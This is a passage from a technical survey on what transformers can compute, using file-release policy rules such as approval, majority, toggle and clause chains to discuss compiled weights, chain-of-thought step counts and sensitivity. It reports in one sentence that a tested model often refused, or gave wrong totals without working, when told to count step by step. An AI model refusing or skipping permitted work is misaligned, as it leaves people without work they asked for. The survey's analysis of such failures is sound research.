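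Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. They wanted models with known inner workings on which researchers could test interpretability tools. Tracr first draws a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each can take. It then turns each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, assigns these to layers, gives every intermediate value its own dimensions in the model's vectors, and writes out the weight matrices. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of entries so far that are "x". The compiled model uses vectors of 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one marks each "x", and one holds the running fraction.

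Tracr needs a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length to list the possible values. It therefore produces a model for logs up to that length, which is a weaker result than one model for all lengths. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector to a standard size, and it approximates numerical functions with straight-line segments.

### C-RASP and the counting head

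Yang and Chiang removed the length limit by dropping most of RASP. In their language, C-RASP, a program can use information from other positions only by counting how many positions, up to and including the current one, satisfy some condition. Each line of a program defines a true-or-false value or a whole number at every position i.

| Operation | Form | Value at position i |
|---|---|---|
| Read | approve(i) | true if entry i is an approval |
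| Logic | ¬P(i), P(i) ∧ Q(i) | "not" and "and" |
| Count | #[j ≤ i] P(j) | how many positions up to i satisfy P |
| Arithmetic | C(i) + D(i), C(i) − D(i), min, max, constants | a whole number |
| Choice | P(i) ? C(i) : D(i) | C(i) if P(i) is true, otherwise D(i) |
| Compare | C(i) ≤ D(i) | true or false |

Each line may use the lines before it. The last line must be true or false, and its value at the last position is the program's answer.

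To compile a count such as #[approve], Yang and Chiang put a start token in front of the log, at position 0, and store true as +1 and false as −1. The start token counts as false. They then set the query and key matrices of an attention head to zero. Every pair of positions gets a score of 0, so the softmax gives each of the i + 1 positions up to i the same share, 1/(i + 1). If C of the entries so far are approvals, the head's output is

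(C − (i + 1 − C)) / (i + 1) = 2C/(i + 1) − 1.

The feed-forward network adds 1 and halves the result, which gives C/(i + 1). This is a fraction instead of a count, but dividing two counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

The network must also turn each comparison into a clean true or false. Let X be the number of approvals minus the number of refusals. The feed-forward network computes

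[min(½, X − ½) − min(0, X)] / (i + 1).

Because X is a whole number, the result is ½/(i + 1) if approvals are ahead and −½/(i + 1) if they aren't. The network also clips every other stored value to one of these two numbers. All the values at a position then have the same absolute value, and layer normalisation rescales each to +1 or −1 for the next layer.

Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program can be compiled into a soft-attention transformer that gives the same answer as the program on logs of every length. The transformer needs no information about positions apart from the start token, and each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in current chatbots.

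### Running the approval and majority rules

The approval rule takes two lines:

- A(i) := #[j ≤ i] approve(j)
- Release(i) := A(i) ≥ 1

The majority rule takes three:

- A(i) := #[j ≤ i] approve(j)
- R(i) := #[j ≤ i] refuse(j)
- Release(i) := R(i) < A(i)

The table runs both programs on the sample log. The fractions are the values that the compiled network holds for A and R.

| i | Entry | A(i) | R(i) | Fractions | Approval | Majority |
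|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | withhold | withhold |
| 2 | approve | 1 | 0 | 1/3, 0 | release | release |
| 3 | press | 1 | 0 | 1/4, 0 | release | release |
| 4 | refuse | 1 | 1 | 1/5, 1/5 | release | withhold |
| 5 | unlock | 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6 | release | withhold |
| 6 | refuse | 1 | 2 | 1/7, 2/7 | release | withhold |
| 7 | press | 1 | 2 | 1/8, 2/8 | release | withhold |
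| 8 | press | 1 | 2 | 1/9, 2/9 | release | withhold |

Each row gives the right answers for the log up to that point, so the last row gives the answers for the whole log. For the majority rule at position 8, X is −1, the feed-forward network produces −1/18, and layer normalisation turns this into −1, which means "withhold".

Programs can also count the results of earlier comparisons. Suppose a stricter rule releases the file only if refusals have never outnumbered approvals. A program can mark each position where A(j) < R(j), count the marks, and check that the count is zero. On the sample log it marks positions 6, 7 and 8, so it withholds the file. The count of marks depends on the results of the comparisons, so this program needs a second layer.

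Yang and Chiang's proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can break the compiled majority program. In a log of 10,000 entries with 3,000 approvals and 2,999 refusals, the two fractions are 0.29997 and 0.29987, and the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds both to the same number. The network then computes a tie and withholds a file that it should release. Weights that compute the single average from the previous section, in which approvals and refusals have opposite signs, follow the same rule in exact arithmetic but avoid this error, because the average is about 0.0001, which bfloat16 can represent.

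Layer normalisation causes another difficulty. The proof requires it to divide by exactly the spread of the values in a vector, but Strobl and colleagues note that every implementation they know of adds a small constant ε before dividing, for numerical stability. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, a value that should become 1 at the end of a log of 1,000 entries comes out at about 0.16. Its sign is still correct, so the approval and majority programs give the right answer. But the stricter program would count marks of unequal size, and its total could be wrong.

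### The latest-switch and toggle rules

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) reports that C-RASP can express the majority rule but not the latest-switch rule or the toggle rule.

For the toggle rule, it is enough to consider logs that contain only presses. At position i there have been i presses, so every comparison between counts of entries compares linear expressions in i, and its result stops changing beyond some length. From then on, a count of the positions where such a condition holds either stays the same or grows by one at every step, so comparisons that use these counts also eventually stop changing. The same argument applies to every line of the program, so on long enough press-only logs the program always gives the same answer, while the correct answer alternates between "release" and "withhold".

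The difficulty with the latest-switch rule is comparing two positions. Let L(p) be the number of locks up to position p, and let i be the end of the log. The file should be released if some unlock entry at position j has L(j) = L(i), because then no lock came after it. C-RASP can't test whether L(j) = L(i), because the condition inside a count can compare numbers at j with each other but not with a number at i. RASP's select operation makes this comparison in the second step of the program above. If a log can contain at most K locks, a C-RASP program can handle the cases L(i) = 0, 1, …, K one by one, but it gets longer as K grows.

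Other constructions can follow both rules. For the latest-switch rule, one hard-attention head is enough. It gives every lock and unlock entry a score of 1 and every other entry 0, and breaks ties in favour of the latest position. The last position therefore attends to the most recent lock or unlock entry and reads which one it is.

Soft attention can follow the latest-switch rule too, at least in exact arithmetic. Let position j have the score j, and let an unlock entry contribute +1, a lock −1 and everything else 0. The softmax weights are then proportional to e^j, so the most recent lock or unlock outweighs all the earlier ones together, and the sign of the average is always correct. On the sample log the average is

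(e⁵ − e) / (e + e² + … + e⁸) ≈ 0.03,

so the file is released. But if a log consists of one unlock followed by 100 harmless entries, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for the common 16-bit formats to represent. These weights are correct at every length on paper and useless after a hundred harmless entries in practice.

The network that Chiang and Cholak constructed for the toggle rule uses two layers and an extra token at position 0. Let k be the number of presses and n the number of tokens, including the extra one.

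1. In the first layer, a head with equal shares computes k/n, in the same way as the C-RASP counting head.
2. The feed-forward network at each position i compares k/n with i/n. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so it marks the one position whose number equals the number of presses.
3. In the second layer, one head gives larger shares to odd-numbered positions and another gives larger shares to even-numbered ones. The network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The result is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

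The sample log has three presses, so the network marks position 3, which is odd. With the strength of the two heads set to 1, the final output is about 0.021, and the probability of "release" is 0.505. As the log's length n grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n². At n = 1,000, an odd number of presses gives "release" a probability of about 0.5000004.

Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation to solve the problem of low confidence. An extra layer puts the output s next to −s and sets everything else to zero, and normalisation then rescales the pair to a fixed size, however small s was. The error in the probability can then be made arbitrarily small at every length, but this again requires ε = 0. With a positive ε, confidence still falls as logs get longer, though more slowly. When they ran the network on strings of 1 to 1,000 symbols, it made no mistakes.

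The construction doesn't apply directly to a chatbot. It uses i/n at each position before the first layer, so it requires the length of the whole log in advance. It also uses the total number of presses at every position, including later presses, but a chatbot computes each position only from what came before it.

### A missing program is not an impossibility proof

If a rule has no C-RASP program, some transformers can't follow it on inputs of every length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes C-RASP as equal in expressive power to transformers that use a fixed number of bits outside attention. Without extra information about positions, such a transformer can't follow the toggle rule on logs of every length. Chiang and Cholak's network avoids this limit because it stores position numbers and fractions that need more bits as the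 log grows. Researchers also use C-RASP to predict which rules a trained model will still follow on longer inputs, which is a separate question.

This equivalence doesn't account for size. To imitate an ordinary attention head, whose attention shares depend on each position's query vector, a C-RASP program needs a separate count for every possible query vector. If each vector contains d numbers of p bits each, there are 2^(pd) possibilities. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this kind of increase in size is sometimes unavoidable.

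Their example is a lookup task. Suppose the prompt lists every file number with m binary digits, 2^m files in all, and marks each file "release" or "withhold". The last entry is the number of the requested file, and the model must give that file's mark. Write L for 2^m. Just before the request arrives, a C-RASP program with s counts has nothing but those counts to remember the list by, and each count is between 0 and L. If two different lists led to the same counts, the program would answer every request in the same way for both, and it would be wrong for a file on which they differ. There are 2^L possible lists and at most (L + 1)^s combinations of counts, so

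(L + 1)^s ≥ 2^L, and therefore s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1).

The number of counts thus grows at least in proportion to 2^m/m, written Ω(2^m/m). For 20-digit file numbers, the program needs at least 52,429 counts.

A single softmax head can do the same task with vectors of m + 2 numbers, or 22 here. Each file number becomes a list of +1s and −1s, and its score is its dot product with the requested number, so each matching digit raises the score and each differing digit lowers it. Altabaa and colleagues multiply the scores by ½ ln(3m), which gives the right file at least 0.41 of the attention and all the other files together at most 0.17. The request gets the rest and contributes 0. With marks of +1 and −1, the sign of the output is therefore always correct, and the number of bits per value needs to grow only with log m.

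They also trained both kinds of model, with file numbers of two to six digits. The softmax models reached 100 per cent accuracy in every run. Models restricted to equal shares, like the compiled C-RASP heads, fell to about 55 per cent at six digits, where guessing would get 50. Part of that drop may be because these models are hard to train, which the theorem does not cover.

Failing to find a short C-RASP program for a rule doesn't show that an ordinary transformer of modest size can't follow it. This matters most for rules that involve looking something up, for example in a list of permissions.

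### Putting the policy in the prompt

All these constructions build the rule into the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit-evaluating transformer, from the previous section, instead reads the rule from its prompt as a threshold circuit in a strict format. The prompt lists the circuit's inputs, each written as the symbol X, and then its gates. Each gate is written as a threshold followed by pointers to the inputs or earlier gates that feed into it. A pointer to item number j is the symbol & followed by j ones, counting items from zero.

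For example, suppose the policy is to release a file if at least two of three officers agree. The prompt contains

`X X X >= 110 & &1 &11`

followed by the officers' votes, say 101. The code 110 means "two out of three", and the three pointers refer to inputs 0, 1 and 2. Each pointer works out which item it refers to from the fraction of tokens that are ones in its code, attends to that item, and fetches its value. The pointers fetch 1, 0 and 1. The gate averages these to get 2/3, compares the result with the threshold fraction, also 2/3, and outputs 1.

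The construction needs average-hard attention and position information of the form i/n. It writes pointers as strings of ones, so a circuit with 1,000 gates, each reading two randomly chosen earlier items, would take about half a million symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal say that other formats would work too.

The clause rule also puts the policy in the prompt, but its clauses can form chains of any length. A circuit of depth two can compute one round of forward chaining. An AND gate for each clause checks its conditions, and an OR gate for each statement checks whether it was already known or some clause has just proved it. Unrolling r rounds gives a circuit of depth 2r, so Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which uses two layers per level of gates, would need 4r layers. With 96 layers, it could handle 24 rounds. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT needs only about one layer per round,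 though only for problems of bounded size. In both cases the number of layers limits how long a chain the model can follow, and anyone who can add clauses to the prompt can write a longer one.

An operator can limit the number of rounds by giving every statement a level and allowing a clause to use only statements from lower levels than its conclusion. With at most r levels above the facts, forward chaining finishes within r rounds, and a simple program can check the levels before the prompt reaches the model. Rejecting clause sets that need too many rounds is less practical because, in general, counting the rounds means running forward chaining, which already gives the answer.

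### What the compiled weights guarantee

If a C-RASP program P computes the rule f, and the compiler turns P into weights θ_P, then T_θP(w) = f(w) for every well-formed log w. This is the robust claim from the first section, and it holds only under several conditions.

The program has to compute the intended rule. If a programmer swaps A and R in the last line of the majority program, the compiler will preserve the mistake and the model will release the wrong files. Jiang and colleagues developed an automatic way to check properties of C-RASP programs, which could catch such mistakes before compilation.

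The input must also have the form the proof assumes, with one start token and exactly one token from the agreed alphabet for each event. If an outsider types "approve" into a comment field in the log, and the system turns that word into the same token as a real approval, the counting head will count it. The model will then have computed the rule correctly on a log that doesn't describe what happened. In the circuit construction, a stray & in the prompt could give a gate an extra argument, and the theorem covers only prompts in the correct format.

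The theorem applies only if the arithmetic is precise enough for the input lengths in use, layer normalisation behaves as the proof requires, and the operator deploys exactly the compiled weights. Fine-tuning the model or storing its weights in fewer bits changes those weights, so the theorem no longer covers it. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of their Tracr models by training an extra matrix that maps the vectors into fewer dimensions. A compressed model may well behave like the original, but someone would have to prove or test that separately.

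An operator who has a correct program for a rule can usually run it as ordinary software and use its output to decide whether to release the file. Compiled transformers are mainly useful for proving what the architecture can do and for testing interpretability tools.

None of these guarantees apply to a network trained on the same task, even if it has the same number of layers and heads as the compiled one and is trained to match the program's attention patterns. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts, for each symbol in a string, how many different symbols occur equally often. They then trained a two-layer transformer on both the correct answers and the program's attention patterns. The transformer learned attention patterns much like the program's and reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on test data, but it still got about one answer in a thousand wrong.

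## How many layers or written reasoning steps the rule needs

A model with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it answers. Developers can raise that limit by adding layers or by letting the model write intermediate results and read them back. Theorists have worked out how many layers or written steps some rules need, and the clause rule needs more as the chain of clauses gets longer.

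### Why reading back written text adds steps

Within one forward pass, each layer uses only what the layer below has computed, so a result in a model with L layers can build on at most L earlier stages of work. A longer log gives each layer more positions to process but adds no stages.

Each written token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. That layer can then use a result that took L layers to compute, and the next pass can add L more stages to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. After T written tokens, the computation can have up to (T + 1)L sequential stages. Only the token passes from the top layer to the bottom, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each step carries at most about 16 bits.

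For the toggle rule, the model can write, for each log entry, whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. On the sample log (lock, approve, press, refuse, unlock, refuse, press, press), it writes even, even, odd, odd, odd, odd, even, odd. Each token depends only on the previous token and one log entry, so the model never has to count all the presses in a single pass.

Written steps also give a model more information during training, because it sees the partial results as well as the final answer. Li and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this benefit from that of the extra computation. They trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, which is the cup problem from the first section. All the models were trained on the same partial results and learned to output them, but only some read their outputs back. Those models could solve the task even with few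 layers, while the others mostly stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing one of five positions.

### What different numbers of steps allow

Theorists show that written steps are powerful in general by constructing transformers that simulate other machines. Li and colleagues' transformer simulates a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, writing one token per gate. The information attached to each position specifies the next gate's type and inputs. The model looks up the values of those inputs, applies the gate and writes the result. With T tokens it can evaluate any circuit of T gates, however deep. The position information depends on the circuit, and both may differ for each input length.

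In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer uses the same weights for all input lengths and writes one token per machine step. *Transformers* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on the theory of neural networks, describes a similar construction. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it has just written and the direction it moves. The model adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then gets the cell's contents from the most recent token that recorded a symbol written there. For example, when the machine checks whether the number of ones in its input is a power of two, the model writes seven tokens for the input 11 (two ones), the last of which is "accept".

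The table lists what each budget of steps allows for inputs of length n.

| Written steps | What some transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only rules in TC0 | majority |
| Proportional to log n | still only rules in TC0 | no known gain |
| Proportional to n | every rule that a finite-state machine can check | the cup problem |
| Proportional to n² | whether a path connects two points in a directed graph | clauses with one condition each |
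| Up to any fixed power of n | exactly the rules in P | the full clause rule |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta write that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can try every possible text at once. For an input of 1,024 tokens, ten written tokens from a two-symbol vocabulary can form only 1,024 texts. For each text, the circuit checks in parallel whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. Each check is a single forward pass, so the circuit's depth stays constant. With n written tokens, there are 2ⁿ possible texts, and the circuit would be exponentially large.

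A Turing machine needs time at most roughly proportional to T² + n² to simulate a transformer that writes T tokens on an input of length n. A transformer whose number of reasoning steps grows linearly with n therefore can't solve any problem that needs much more than quadratic time.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses average-hard attention, doesn't let a position attend to itself, and applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector. These are modest changes to a standard transformer, but the theorem doesn't cover commercial models as they are.

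### Forward chaining on a growing chain

Suppose the prompt contains the fact A and the clauses "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then release". Forward chaining proves B in the first round, C in the second and "release" in the third. A chain of n statements takes n − 1 rounds. The clauses may appear in any order, mixed with others that don't lead to "release", so the model can't rely on reading the chain from left to right.

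Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT, which performs about one round per layer, needs n + 1 layers for such a chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found a much faster method for clauses with a single condition:

1. Mark every pair of statements that one clause connects: A to B, B to C, and C to release.
2. Join pairs that share a middle statement. This adds A to C, and B to release.
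3. Join pairs again. This adds A to release, so the query is provable.

Each repetition takes two layers and doubles the length of the connections the model can detect. The first layer tests every combination of start, middle and end statements, and the second checks whether any middle statement links the start to the end. Preparation takes another 17 layers and reading off the answer takes one, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

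The third option is for the model to write down each statement as soon as it proves it, first "B", then "C", then "release". If each statement has its own token, this takes n − 1 written steps, the same as the number of rounds.

| Statements in the chain | Written steps | Layers, one round each | Layers, doubling | Padding tokens for doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 22 | 64 |
| 16 | 15 | 17 | 26 | 4,096 |
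| 128 | 127 | 129 | 32 | 2.1 million |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,025 | 38 | 1.1 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,577 | 58 | about 10¹⁸ |

The larger numbers in the third column extend Zhang and colleagues' pattern beyond the problem sizes in their proof.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion statements, and describe this limit as practically unbounded. But their construction uses n³ blank padding tokens, one for each combination of three statements, so a context window of a million tokens has room for only 99 statements. The construction also needs some attention heads that attend to later positions, which current chatbots don't have.

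Doubling stops working when clauses have several conditions. A stretch of single-condition clauses can be summarised by its start and its end. With a clause such as "if A and B then C", the summary would have to list which sets of statements are enough to prove C, and n statements form 2ⁿ sets. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer with a logarithmic number of layers can't solve Horn inference in general unless NC equals P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth bounded by some fixed power of log n, and most theorists believe it is smaller than P. Written steps don't have this limitation, because the theorem about P shows that some transformer can finish the procedure in a polynomial number of steps.

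### What extra layers achieve in training

For rules that a finite-state machine can check, Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. It merges entries in pairs, like the circuit for the cup problem in the first section. By this formula, 32 layers can handle logs of up to about 64 entries, and 80 layers up to about 262,000. Their paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round the logarithm up.

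They also tested how many layers trained models need. The task was a version of the cup problem that allows only half of the 120 possible rearrangements, and they trained each model on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 entries. For each model they recorded the furthest position at which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. Among models with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers d needed to reach position n followed

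d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

About five more layers therefore doubled the length a model could handle. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven entries. The slope of 4.8 is close to the construction's slope of 4, so training here came near what the theory shows is possible. But the researchers kept only the best training run for each size. A model that is 95 per cent accurate also still breaks the rule on one log in twenty.

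A transformer can also get more depth without more weights by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. This design, called a looped transformer, can repeat the block more times on longer inputs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that, with enough padding, looping increases what a transformer can compute in the same way that extra depth does for a circuit.

### Padding adds parallel work only

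Some developers insert filler tokens, often called pause tokens, such as "…" before the answer. These tokens all go through the layers at the same time, so they don't add sequential steps of computation.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that, with polynomially many filler tokens, transformers of constant precision compute exactly AC0 and those of logarithmic precision compute exactly TC0. In their construction, each filler token represents one gate of a circuit or one connection between gates, and two transformer layers evaluate one level of the circuit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves the matching result for average-hard attention mentioned in the second section. Polynomial padding can't take a transformer with a fixed number of layers beyond TC0, so padding alone can't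 make the full clause rule expressible unless TC0 equals P.

Filler can still help with rules inside TC0. London and Kanade's two-layer transformers learned the toggle rule with pause tokens but seemed unable to learn it without them. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that dots helped much less than written partial results, even when the dots far outnumbered the log entries. They also proved that hard-attention transformers would need more than any polynomial number of dots. Their theorem is consistent with London and Kanade's because soft attention with logarithmic precision can count and hard attention can't.

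He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that the bound on a single pass also limits what any trained model can compute without writing anything. This does not guarantee that the steps a model does write accurately describe how it reached its answer.

### How few steps are enough

Each written reasoning step adds time and expense, so developers try to use fewer. But some rules require a minimum number of steps that no training method can reduce, at least in simplified models of a transformer.

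Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to the length of the log to follow the toggle rule. Each hard-attention head looks at one position, but the whole log can influence which position that is, so it isn't enough to say that each step reads only a few entries. Their proof has three parts:

1. Fix a small share of the log entries so that they capture the attention of most heads. Each value in the network then depends on at most some constant number of the entries that are still free.
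2. Suppose the model writes far fewer tokens than there are entries. Each written token depends on only a few free entries, so fixing those as well determines the entire written text and the answer.
3. Most of the log is still free at this point. But changing any one entry into or out of a press changes the correct answer, so the model must be wrong on some log.

The argument also covers the majority rule, because fixing a tenth of the entries can't decide which side wins. It doesn't cover the approval rule, where a single approval decides the answer. If a finite-state machine can check a rule, a hard-attention transformer needs either no written steps to check it or a number that grows at least linearly with the input length.

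The researchers also trained transformers on logs of up to 500 entries and had them write only every k-th partial result. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. He and colleagues tested shortened written reasoning on a version of the cup problem, and only the models that wrote one step per entry solved it.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, derive minimum step counts from a different simplification. They cut the input at an arbitrary point and allow only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually selected tokens to pass from the first part to the second. The first part of a log can contain many different numbers of approvals, so a fixed number of bits can't distinguish them all. Two beginnings with different counts then pass on the same information, even though some ending requires a different answer for each. They prove that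 such a model needs a number of written steps that grows linearly with input length for the majority rule. It needs none for the toggle rule, because one bit can record whether the count so far is odd.

The table compares how many written steps the five rules need under different assumptions. "Linear" means at least proportional to the length of the input.

| Rule | Hard attention | Fixed number of bits across any cut | Soft attention, logarithmic precision |
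|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | none | none | none |
| Latest switch | none | none | none |
| Majority | linear | linear | none |
| Toggle | linear | none | none |
| Clause | linear | linear | more than logarithmic, unless TC0 = P |

Because of these disagreements, the minimum for the majority and toggle rules depends on which simplification best describes a real model. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any transformer design could solve their tasks in fewer than linearly many steps and still be learnable in practice. The clause rule needs many steps under every assumption, because the query may lie behind any of many branches, unless each statement in the prompt leads to only one other. The model can then follow the chain directly, and Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of steps depends only on the chain's length, however many other clauses the prompt contains.

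Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 500 problems at each of several sizes. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy on the majority rule and on finding paths in a graph fell quickly to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. In another test, they switched internal reasoning off and told the model to write out its reasoning in a set number of words. On graphs with 101 points, 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but 50 or 100 were not.

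An operator who sets a fixed limit on reasoning tokens also limits the size of the policy the model can apply. If the number of steps a rule needs grows linearly with input length, halving the length of the reasoning only doubles the longest input that fits within the limit.

### Whether the model takes the steps correctly

The theorems about written steps prove that there are weights with which a transformer writes the right tokens, but a trained model may still write wrong ones, and one wrong token can make every later step wrong. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all T steps are correct is p^T. At 99.9 per cent per step, this is about 88 per cent for the 127 steps of a 128-statement chain and 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. For a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the model can make only about one error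 per 100,000 steps on average.

Errors in real models are often not independent. A model may fail repeatedly on the same kind of entry, or notice a mistake and correct it. The effect of an error also depends on the rule. In the toggle rule, a second wrong flip cancels the first. After 1,000 steps at 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, only 37 per cent of the texts contain no error, but the final answer is right about 57 per cent of the time, which is still close to guessing. In the clause rule, a single wrongly proved statement can be enough to release the file, and no later step of forward chaining removes that statement.

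A model may also skip a procedure it seems able to carry out. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count ones step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. With internal reasoning on, it solved these problems almost perfectly.

### Learning procedures that extend to longer problems

An operator can't train a model on chains of every length, so the model has to learn a procedure that still works on longer chains. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on when theory can guarantee this. It assumes an idealised learner that is given every correct written text up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces them all. Earlier work guarantees that such a learner extends a procedure to longer inputs if C-RASP, the counting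 language from the previous section, can express the procedure with some added information about positions. The paper shows that if the vocabulary is finite, every yes-or-no rule with a written procedure of this kind is in TC0. Written steps can let a transformer compute rules outside TC0, but this guarantee doesn't cover learning to do so. Unless TC0 equals P, the guarantee therefore can't cover the full clause rule with a finite vocabulary, whatever format the written steps take.

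Written steps extend the guarantee within TC0. C-RASP can't express the toggle rule in one pass, but it can express a procedure that writes "even" and "odd" in turn until it has written one more token than there are presses. Each step only compares two counts. For the three presses in the sample log, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last token, "odd", is the answer.

Copying arbitrary text and finding the most recent value of something are both obstacles to more general procedures. The second is the latest-switch problem again, which the Turing machine construction has to solve at every step. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing what the model writes. Each memory cell gets its own token, called a signpost, and the model records only changes of value. If a cell starts as "locked" and the text contains two changes from locked to unlocked and one change back, the counts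 differ, so the cell is now unlocked. The model never has to find the latest entry. In this format, the learner can extend a simulation of any Turing machine to longer runs, and the number of written steps grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. However, the vocabulary has to grow with the problem.

In the researchers' experiments, transformers trained from scratch didn't extend ordinary written procedures for the toggle rule, the cup problem or Boolean formulas to longer inputs. Adding signposts and records of changes improved their performance on longer inputs. Similar formatting also helped existing language models that the researchers prompted without further training.

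Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied gradient descent instead of an idealised learner. They considered a one-layer transformer on problems in which each variable's value comes from applying an action to the previous variable's value. They proved that gradient descent finds weights that solve these problems by writing the values one at a time, even for a version of the cup problem that lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. Kraus and colleagues' limit doesn't rule this out, because the number of variable names in the proof grows without bound.

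The learned procedure works on much longer problems if, for any two values, exactly one action turns the first into the second. Rotations of a six-position dial have this property. So do the two possible effects of an entry under the toggle rule, which are to switch between odd and even or to change nothing. Rearrangements of five cups don't have it, because 24 different rearrangements move a given cup from the first place to the third. For these, Huang and colleagues proved that the model extends its procedure only to problems longer by a constant factor. In their experiments, models trained on problems with five actions stayed accurate on far longer problems when the actions were rotations, but did poorly when they were rearrangements.

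They extended the harder procedure to longer problems by training the model on its own written solutions. A model trained on correct solutions of length 5 wrote solutions of length 10, trained on those, and went on to lengths 20 and 40. They proved that enough rounds of this training reach the longest problems the setup allows. The method needs no new correct answers, but it works only if the model's solutions at each new length are accurate enough to learn from.

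## Whether gradient descent finds the compliant weights

An existence theorem proves that some weights comply with a rule, but training does not examine every weight setting. It starts from random weights and improves them in small steps,

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t).

Gradient descent updates the weights by subtracting η∇L at each step. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step. Because every step depends only on the slope at the current weights, training can easily miss compliant weights if the loss is low only in a tiny region around them.

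The toggle rule is the standard example. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network, the output on a log of 1,000 tokens is only about 0.000002 above or below zero, and layer normalisation then enlarges it. If training got every weight right except for one that adds 0.001 to this output, the enlarged value would be positive for every log of that length, and the model would always release the file. The same error would do no harm on the sample log, where the output is 0.021. Chiang and Cholak noticed that a small change to one parameter greatly increased the loss. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that every transformer that follows such a rule is this sensitive to small errors in its weights on long enough inputs.

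### Average sensitivity

Suppose a log w has n entries, each of one of two types. The sensitivity s(w, f) is the number of entries whose change would flip the correct answer. The average sensitivity of the rule f is the mean over all 2ⁿ logs:

as_n(f) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ_w s(w, f).

For the toggle rule, changing any entry to or from a press flips the answer, so every log has sensitivity n. For the majority rule, a single change matters only if the vote is close. Of the eight possible logs with three entries, the two unanimous ones have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. In longer logs, the share of close votes is of order 1/√n and each has a sensitivity of about n/2, so the average is of order √n.

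The table also includes a rule that theorists call FIRST, whose answer depends only on the first symbol. A permission flag at the start of a prompt works this way.

| Rule | Entry types | Average sensitivity | Value at n = 101 | Logs with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | approve, other | 2n/2ⁿ | about 10⁻²⁸ | all but n + 1 |
| Majority | approve, refuse | about 0.8√n | 8.0 | 84 per cent at n = 101 |
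| Latest switch | lock, unlock | 1 | 1 | none |
| FIRST | flag, no flag | 1 | 1 | none |
| Toggle | press, other | n | 101 | none |

If every entry is a lock or an unlock, the latest-switch rule depends only on the last entry. Even with harmless entries, no log has sensitivity zero, because changing the most recent lock to an unlock, or the reverse, flips the answer. The clause rule's sensitivity depends on how the prompt encodes the clauses.

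### Why sensitive rules have sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin's argument has three steps:

1. Attention averages over positions. Without layer normalisation, changing one of n entries changes the vector at any other position by an amount of order 1/n at most.
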